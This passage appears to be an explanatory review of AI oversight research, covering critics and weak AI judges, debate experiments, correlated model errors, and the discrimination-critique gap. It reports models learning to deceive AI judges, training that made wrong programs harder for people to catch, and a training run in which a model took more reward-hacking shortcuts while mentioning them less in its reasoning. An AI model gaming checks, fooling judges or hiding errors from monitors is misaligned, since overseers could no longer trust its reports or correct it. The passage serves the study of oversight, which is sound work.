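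The paper gives the example of checking the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). A quick random test misses a wrong product at most half the time. If people do each test correctly about 99% of the time, and the model responds adequately at the same rate, five tests accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the matrices in full is an exact check, but it is harder. If people do it correctly 94% of the time, they could accept a wrong product up to 6% of the time. The paper assumes these reliability figures to show how several easy checks can be safer than one hard one.

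Another example is a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements. If the schedule breaks only one of them, a random check has a 1% chance of finding the problem. With c = 0.9, the person needs more than 300 successful checks to keep the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. By then, the guaranteed chance that a good schedule will pass is practically zero.

When the schedule is bad, a critique that names one clash can replace all these checks. But when the critic finds no clash, the person doesn't know how likely it is to have missed one. The paper suggests combining checks prompted by the conversation with random checks, so that the person can follow up leads and still have a guarantee about what the leads don't cover.

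The researchers have tested the approach only with AI models in the person's place, so nobody knows what value of c real checkers would achieve. An average success rate from an experiment would not be enough, because the guarantee requires c to hold in every round and for whatever the model writes, including accurate material presented in a way that makes mistakes more likely.

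## Giving the critique to a weaker AI judge

Developers often replace the human checker with a second model, the AI judge, because training needs more judgments than people can make and human ratings go out of date as a model changes. The judge reads the answer and the critique and decides whether the answer deserves a reward.

Researchers also use a weak AI judge of a strong model's work as a cheap stand-in for a person supervising a model more capable than they are. These experiments test whether a critique can help a judge assess answers it could not have produced, but not how people behave, including how readily they defer to a machine. Unlike a person, the judge has also probably learned from much the same text as the model it judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI models, so results from one kind of judge may not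 hold for the other.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal ran the most direct test of a critique's value to a weak judge. They described it in May 2026 in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and in a longer paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model answered a question, and a second copy of it acted as the critic. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The judge could see the whole question and answer, so the critic had no hidden text to reveal. An earlier study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had found little or no benefit from debate under these conditions.

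The questions had answers that a program could check. One set was 976 programming-contest problems, where a solution had to pass hidden tests. The other was the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The answer counts only if every cell is right.

The critic could agree or disagree with the answer, and it lost if it objected to a correct one. The baseline had no critic, and the answering model defended its own answer in two speeches. This baseline is a fairer comparison than the consultancies described earlier, because the model only had to defend an answer it had chosen.

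Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of one F1 score for recognising right answers and another for recognising wrong ones. If 74 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 74% accurate, but its F1 scores are 0.85 and 0, so its macro-F1 is only about 0.43.

### Gains on three pairs out of five

The table gives the change in macro-F1 when the judge saw a debate with the critic instead of the one-sided defence. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, show how often the critic objected.

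| Answering model and critic | Judge | Task | Change in points | Wrong answers the critic objected to | Right answers the critic objected to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 73% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 78% | 1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 49% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 47% | 4% |
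| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 63% | 16% |

The last two changes could be due to chance. On the other three pairs, the judges mainly accepted fewer wrong answers, which fell from 16–28% of all answers to 8–19%. The share of right answers they rejected changed by less than three percentage points. Accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one.

Extra text alone doesn't explain the gain on code. Elasky and colleagues also gave the judge two independent answers, each with its own defence. This made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score.

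Part of the largest gain on code came from a poor baseline. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the answering model's defence and to look for an input on which the program failed. With this prompt and no critic, the Qwen judge rejected too many correct programs. A simpler prompt raised the baseline from 0.69 to 0.77 but barely changed the score with a critic, so the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Even with a critic, the judge could still reject a correct program under the original prompt. In one debate, it did so because it thought the program overwrote the last item of a list, although the line above the one it cited prevents this.

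The critic also helped a stronger judge less. With Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, the critic added 3.3 points under the original prompt and 1.9 points under the simpler one, though the 1.9-point gain could be chance.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In 94 to 99% of cases on the three pairs that gained, judges who saw only the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. The shorter version cost between a quarter and a half as much. This supports using a single critique when the judge can see everything, though later speeches might still matter with trained debaters.

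### What the critic and the judge must each do

Elasky and colleagues first considered whether the critic helps whenever a model is better at judging answers than at producing them. All the answering models were better at judging, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing. They solved 60 to 74% of the problems but judged 76 to 91% of answers correctly.

They propose two conditions instead. The critic must classify answers better than the judge does alone, and the judge must check the objection against the question and the answer rather than repeat it.

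The first condition explains why only the Opus judge in the table improved, even though its critic objected to about as few wrong answers as the gpt-oss critic. The Opus 4.5 judge alone misjudged 37% of answers, while its critic misjudged 22%, so the judge could gain from its more accurate critic. The gpt-oss critic was slightly less accurate than its judge, misjudging 20% of answers when the judge alone misjudged 17%.

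For the second condition, another model read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and noted whether the judge had done any checking of its own. On the three pairs that gained, judges who read full speeches checked in at least 88% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of cases after a one-sided defence but only 31% after a debate. For Qwen3-4B the figure fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges seem to have checked less because a critic was present.

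Because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show whether each is necessary. The evidence that judges weigh the reasons is also weaker than the checking rates suggest. On the pairs that gained, a judge with a critic scored within three points of the critic, as it would if it simply copied the critic's verdict. Elasky and colleagues did not compare full critiques with bare verdicts. Copying would be a problem because the judge would also copy a dishonest critic.

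### Two cases that turn out differently

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* illustrates the conditions with one success and one failure, but its printed transcripts contradict its summaries of both.

In the success, the task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a target s. A node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it. The root's subtree contains all n nodes and each of the others contains at least one, so the smallest possible total is

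n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1.

The program reported that no tree exists only if s, the target total, was below n. For n = 3 and s = 3, it should have reported this too, but it printed a tree with a total of 5. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples in the question and accepted the program. After the debate, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3 and rejected the program.

According to the paper's summary, the critic supplied the bound and the failing case. In the transcript, however, the critic's official position is "No correctness bugs found." The bound appears only in its working notes, where the critic then switches to defending the program because it was instructed not to change position. The judge chose the failing input itself and marked both the program and the critic wrong. The notes may have helped the judge, if it saw them, and so may a faulty check of the input n = 2, s = 2 in the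 critic's opening. Either way, the critic had made no objection for the judge to confirm.

The paper's successful puzzle case is similar. The critic noticed that the proposed grid contained the input pattern twice, but dismissed this because the rule might produce it, and agreed with the wrong answer. The judge looked for the same duplication in the example grids, found none, and rejected the answer.

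In the reported failure, the task was to find the smallest number of grid points that seals off every point within distance n of the origin. The critic objected that the program prints 0 instead of 1 for n = 0. The judge replied that the program treats n = 0 as a special case and prints 1, then accepted the program with 99% confidence. The full program does contain this special case, so the objection was false and the judge was right to dismiss it, although the authors say the judge made the special case up.

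The program is still wrong, because for n = 4 it prints 16 when the smallest number is 20. The critic reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. The judge refuted that reason and accepted the wrong answer, whereas copying the critic's verdict would have given the right result.

These cases cast doubt on the account of how the critiques helped, but they don't affect the macro-F1 results, which come from hidden tests and exact grids. The checking rates have the same weakness as the summaries, because they come from one model's labels of the transcripts, which no person had verified.

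False objections can also look as checkable as valid ones. In another case, the critic traced a correct program line by line, left out a subtraction, and concluded that the program prints −1 instead of 3. The answering model pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated its trace. Critics objected to correct answers more often on code than on puzzles. The authors suggest that a judge can easily believe a wrong trace unless it runs the code, whereas an invented puzzle rule has to fit several examples.

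### An audit on a small sample

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions before using a critic on a new kind of task. This requires a small sample of answers that are typical of the task and already known to be right or wrong.

Suppose the sample has 200 answers, 50 of them wrong. The judge alone rejects 25 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.74. The critic objects to 38 wrong answers and 8 right ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.86. The critic passes the first test, because the judge could gain up to 12 points by using the critic's verdicts well. If the two scores were about equal, more rounds of debate would be unlikely to help.

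The second test is to give the judge the critiques and read a sample of its responses. The judge should have checked the objection by running the failing input, recalculating the disputed step or looking up the cell in question. If it only restated the critic's claim, it fails, even if its verdict is right.

The two cases above suggest a third test, which the authors don't include, of whether the objections are true. Someone who knows the errors can mark which of the 38 objections to wrong answers identify a real error. Giving the judge the same answers with valid and with false objections would then show whether it upholds the valid ones more often.

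The audit depends on a reliable answer key. In an earlier debate experiment by two of the authors, judges accepted 90% of the wrong answers on a set of Python tasks, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. The authors traced much of this to ambiguous questions and faulty tests, and a later review found such faults in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. The authors also left out mathematics problems that have only a final answer to check, because models often reached the right number through unsound steps. On such problems, a critic that correctly finds the bad step would count as wrong.

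Five pairs of models are too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule. The tasks were chosen because a program can check them, and it is not known whether the method works for research plans or long pieces of writing. The experiments measured only how well judges labelled existing answers, and a model trained on those labels might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

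A second model can signal a possible error without writing a critique. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how surprising one model's answer is to another. The second model reads the question and the answer, and at each token (a word or part of a word) it has a probability for what comes next. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T,

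surprise = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) ÷ T).

If the second model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.8, the surprise is 1.25, and if it gives a probability of 0.02, the surprise is 50. In the paper's example, one model's answer is that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the other gives "1942" a low probability.

The method is meant to catch errors that a model makes with confidence, which its own uncertainty can't reveal. Gorbett and Jana measured how well the surprise separated wrong answers from right ones (0.5 is chance). On MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the surprise averaged 0.73 and the answering model's own uncertainty averaged 0.59. On school mathematics the difference was smaller, 0.62 against 0.58. Having the second model solve the mathematics problems and comparing the answers worked far better, at about 0.90, but takes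 more computation.

On MMLU, a second model of the same size from another family was as useful as a much stronger one. The signal failed when both models lacked the same knowledge. For one pair with nearly equal scores on trivia questions, the signal fell to 0.42, worse than chance. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Gorbett and Jana did not test the case that matters most for oversight, in which the second model is weaker than the first.

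High surprise also gives a checker nothing to look up. Surprise could help select answers for a critic or a person to examine, but low surprise is poor evidence that an answer is right.

### Errors that models share

In all five pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic was a copy of the answering model and the judge came from the same company. If related models tend to miss the same errors, this setup makes errors harder to catch.

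Models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Shared wrong answers were more common between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when different companies made them, so the problem may grow as models improve.

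Models are especially lenient toward their own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in mathematics when the solutions were its own. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 had trouble finding errors in any stronger model's solutions, so judges may also miss errors for reasons other than leniency toward their own work.

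In the broadest comparison, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine kinds of task. They measured the gain from a judge as

share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the judge accepts are right, judging adds 15 points. Gains were largest when the judge came from a different model family than the model it judged, and smallest when a model judged its own answers. The judge accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled the other model's. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, perhaps because they had already looked for mistakes while answering.

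Choosing a critic from another family should therefore help, but it doesn't make the critic independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one statement follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes, and the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors also overlapped between language models and models built specifically to make such judgments, and that the overlap persisted in more capable versions.

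A small check in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) suggests instead that a DeepSeek judge did not favour answers from DeepSeek models. It gave scores about 0.12 higher than a Gemini judge did, whether or not the answers came from a DeepSeek model. However, two judges that show no such favouritism can still miss the same errors.

All these studies measured verdicts or scores, not how judges respond to a written critique. A judge that would miss an error on its own might still confirm it when a critic from another model family gives it an input that makes the answer fail. Testing this would require varying the critic's and the judge's model families separately, on answers whose errors are already known.

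## Errors the critic does not state and explanations shaped by training

If a critic and a judge are both unable to recognize an error, both will miss it. A critic can also detect that an answer is flawed but leave the flaw out of its critique, so a checker who reads only the critique never learns of it. Saunders and colleagues devised a way to measure how much critiques leave out.

### Three scores for one model

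Their model could write answers, give verdicts on them and critique them. To compare these abilities, they had it write two answers to the same question and then scored different ways of choosing between them:

- The *generator* score is the average quality of a single answer, which is what choosing at random would give.
- The *discriminator* score is the average quality of the answers that the model's own verdicts favour, meaning those it rates as less likely to have a flaw.
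- The *critique* score is the average quality of the answers that come through criticism better. The model critiques both answers, a checker decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

The *discrimination-critique gap* is the discriminator score minus the critique score. If it is positive, the model's verdicts separate good answers from bad ones better than its critiques do, even when someone checks the critiques.

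In a hypothetical example, a model answers half of its questions correctly, so its generator score is 50%. Choosing by verdict raises this to 65% and choosing by critique raises it to 60%, so the gap is 5 percentage points.

The gap looks small partly because the choice often makes no difference. If the two answers are right or wrong independently, a quarter of the pairs contain two right answers, a quarter contain two wrong ones, and half contain one of each. Even perfect choices would therefore be right only 75% of the time. Choosing by the verdicts gives the right answer in 80% of the mixed pairs (25% + 0.8 × 50% = 65% of all pairs), and choosing by the critiques does so in 70%, a difference of one right answer in every ten mixed pairs.

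Both answers have to be to the same question because a model that judged single answers could score well just by recognising hard questions. That would not help a checker find where an answer goes wrong.

### Where critiques fell behind verdicts

Verdicts did better than critiques on summaries and on the logic task, where a critique names a false clause, but critiques did better on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions.

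Critiques can score higher than the model's own verdicts because the checker contributes to the score. Suppose the model can't tell which of two sums is wrong, so its verdict is no better than chance. If it must criticise both sums, it names a digit in each as wrong. The checker works out those digits, rejects the objection to the correct sum and, if the model has found the wrong digit in the other, upholds that objection. Saunders and colleagues consider this a real advantage of involving a person.

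On the artificial tasks, however, the checker was a program that never upheld a false objection. The experiment on COVID-19 claims showed that people sometimes do, so the critique score would be lower with human checkers.

A positive gap doesn't prove that the model has found a specific error and left it unstated. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a labeller's writing style and predict flaws because that labeller's summaries tend to have them. Its verdicts would then be better than chance even if it had found no specific error in the summary. The quality scores for summaries were also uncertain because they came from labellers, who often overlook flaws.

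Larger models did not clearly have smaller gaps. The gap may have shrunk with size on most of the artificial tasks, but the trend went the other way on the reading questions. On summaries it stayed about the same, because the models' verdicts improved about as fast as their critiques. The largest models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries than the smallest models did, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. Labellers found nothing to criticise in more than 30% of the best model's summaries, compared with less than 15% of the weakest model's.

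### Whether better prompting would close the gap

One objection to these results is that nobody had tried very hard to elicit the missing critiques. The models had learned to write a short critique without reasoning first. A developer could instead have a model check the answer sentence by sentence, or write many critiques and keep the best. A model that fails to name an error under one prompt may still name it under another, so the 2022 gap is better read as a measure of one method than as a limit on what models can explain.

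The 2026 tests of critics partly support this objection. The strongest models nearly always named the real defect in short hardware designs, so critics seem to leave little unstated on short, precise tasks. On university-level proofs, critics' reasons were still correct less often than their verdicts. These tests measure something slightly different from the 2022 gap, because they also count verdicts that were right by luck.

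Better prompting can also improve both verdicts and critiques, as it did when weaker models had to analyse a hardware design before judging it. If both improve equally, the checker gets better critiques, but the gap between the two remains.

A critic may leave some errors unstated however it is prompted. Saunders and colleagues expected the gap to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks, and they acknowledged that their approach cannot handle problems a model is unable to put into words. An obfuscated argument is an extreme case, since a critic can detect with high confidence that it contains a false step without being able to identify the step. Rewards that penalise invented errors but not missed ones could lead critics to leave more errors unstated, because a critic that detects a likely flaw but can't locate it risks a penalty if it names one.

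Developers can reduce the harm by not treating an answer as approved just because the critic names no error. If the critic names no error but rates the answer 70% likely to be flawed, a person should review the whole answer. The reviewer loses the main benefit of a critique, which is having something specific to check, but still knows which answers need the time.

### Training on a check that misses errors

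The tests so far treated the critic and the answers as fixed. Training changes both and can make text more persuasive without making it more accurate.

The faults that later researchers found in the study by Wen and colleagues were in its story questions. The study also had a programming experiment, in which a model was rewarded when its programs passed the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward as a stand-in for human ratings because people in a pilot had judged programs by writing only two or three simple tests. The reward agreed with people's judgments almost as well as people agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

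Ten students then judged programs from before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the programs from after training, although the share of correct programs had barely changed. The share of wrong programs they approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase in their mistakes. The programs had become harder to read, so the students had to rely more on testing, and some of the wrong programs passed every test they wrote. With only ten students, the increase was just large enough to be statistically significant.

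The experiment shows that training against a weak automatic check can produce a model that misleads people who took no part in the training. Wen and colleagues deliberately used a weak reward, so the experiment doesn't show how common such effects are in commercial training. When they trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

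The researchers also tried to find the errors without asking for an explanation, by training a detector on the model's internal activity. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model that others had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the model from this study. Perhaps the model had no internal sign of its mistakes, or perhaps the method picks up something peculiar to deliberate sabotage. Either way, developers can't assume that they will be able to find the errors a critic leaves out by examining its internal activity.

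### Judges that pass a fixed test and fail in training

An AI judge that reads a whole response and reasons about it should be harder to satisfy than two simple tests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when models are trained to satisfy such a judge.

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge to score responses to general requests from 0 to 9, and trained smaller judges to predict its scores. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. On a fixed set of responses, the two kinds differed only modestly in how well they agreed with the reference judge. The researchers then trained other models to earn high scores from the small judges.

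When the small judge did not reason, the scores it gave kept rising while the reference judge's scores began to fall, so the model was exploiting the small judge's mistakes. With a reasoning judge, the reference judge's scores rose too. Those scores alone would suggest that reasoning judges prevent this exploitation.

When the researchers read the responses, they found that the trained models had earned their high scores with text that deceived the judges, even though the reference judge's instructions included a rule meant to prevent this. The same kind of text deceived GPT-4.1, the usual judge for a public benchmark. On that benchmark, a model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing and ranked above much stronger models.

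A good score on a fixed test therefore did not predict how well a judge would perform once a model was trained against it. A stronger judge also was not an independent check on a weaker one, because the same text deceived both. Only reading the responses exposed the failure, and such reading is hard to rely on when the answers are too difficult for people to assess.

These judges scored the models' ordinary responses, so the experiment doesn't directly concern critiques. But a critic rewarded for convincing a judge is in the same position as these models. Khan and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem without any training. Selecting the most persuasive arguments from a single adviser made an AI judge less accurate.

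### Training answers to be easy to check

Training can also help the checker. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied this at OpenAI with GPT-4-family models and school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

They first trained a model only to reach correct final answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. The reward favoured neither misleading people nor writing clearly.

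Kirchner and colleagues then defined what it would mean for a model's solutions to be checkable by a verifier, which in their study was a much smaller model. The definition has two parts:

- *Completeness*: the model produces correct solutions, and the verifier accepts them.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those from a similar model that is trying to mislead it.

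No real verifier meets this standard perfectly, so they trained toward it in rounds. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The larger model then wrote solutions in two roles, one helpful and one misleading, and the next verifier learned from the results. In most of the experiments they report, the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computation as the larger model's.

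Let v be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for solutions to the same problem. In the helpful role, the reward was

v if v > 0 and the solution is right,
−v if v > 0 and the solution is wrong,
−1 if v ≤ 0.

A convincing wrong solution therefore lowers the model's reward by as much as an equally convincing right one raises it. The model is also penalized for a right solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average, so it can't succeed with correct but obscure work. The misleading role had the opposite rewards and penalties for right and wrong solutions.

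After the training, the helpful solutions were as easy for people to judge as before, and many more were correct. The model still solved fewer problems than the one trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax* and suggest that a model might avoid it by working out its answer first and then writing a separate proof for the checker.

The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new models to exploit them, and these models needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. With verifiers ten times larger than the main ones, no attack after the first round succeeded within the amount of training allowed.

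The misleading solutions also improved. Their errors became subtler, and people caught fewer of them, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Kirchner and colleagues suggest training critics on such solutions, much as OpenAI had done with bugs that contractors had planted.

The verifier did not become more robust when it was as large as the model it checked, perhaps because a model can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. If so, using copies of the answering model as critics during training carries a risk that tests on existing answers would not reveal. The training also required problems with known answers, and it is unclear how well results from 45-second judgments of school mathematics apply to work that takes an expert hours to check.

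*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) gives more recent evidence that retraining the judge helps. Its judge learned to estimate whether an answer came from a collection of good reference answers, and kept learning as the answering model improved. Used as the only reward, these estimates matched or beat rewards based on checking the answers in arithmetic, code and chemistry. The judge's continued training and its capacity were the two things that made the method work.

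This evidence is about correctness and doesn't show that the answers became easier to check. The same method also trained a model to write medical research grant abstracts that fooled human experts and AI judges more successfully than those from leading models. Resembling good work is a useful goal when good work is also correct, but a critic's false objection can resemble a valid one.

### Pressure on what a model admits

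Training can also teach a model to leave things out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google looked for shortcuts in a small training run that had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, the working notes it produces before its answer. A shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

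During the training, the model's reasoning used terms related to shortcuts 61% less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reward was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, though the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model.

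The case concerns a model's reasoning about its own work, whereas a critic usually examines someone else's answer and writes its critique for a reader. The closest parallel is a model that criticises its own answers and loses reward whenever it admits a flaw. It can avoid the loss by making fewer mistakes or by mentioning fewer of them, and mentioning fewer may be easier to learn. DeepSeek instead rewards accurate self-assessment, so a model that has written a flawed proof gets a higher reward for admitting the flaw.

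A separate critic could also learn to leave errors unmentioned if its developers penalise false alarms too heavily or reward it for approving answers that people like. If a critic objects to 30% of a model's answers early in training and 15% later, the model may be making half as many errors, or the critic may have stopped mentioning half of them.

Developers can distinguish these explanations by keeping 100 answers with known errors out of training and giving them to the critic at both points. If it identifies the error in 60 of them each time, the answers have probably improved. If that number falls to 30 but the critic still marks 70 of them as wrong, training has widened the discrimination-critique gap. If it also marks fewer of them as wrong, the critic may have become worse at finding errors or may have learned not to flag errors it still detects, and this test can't distinguish the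 two.
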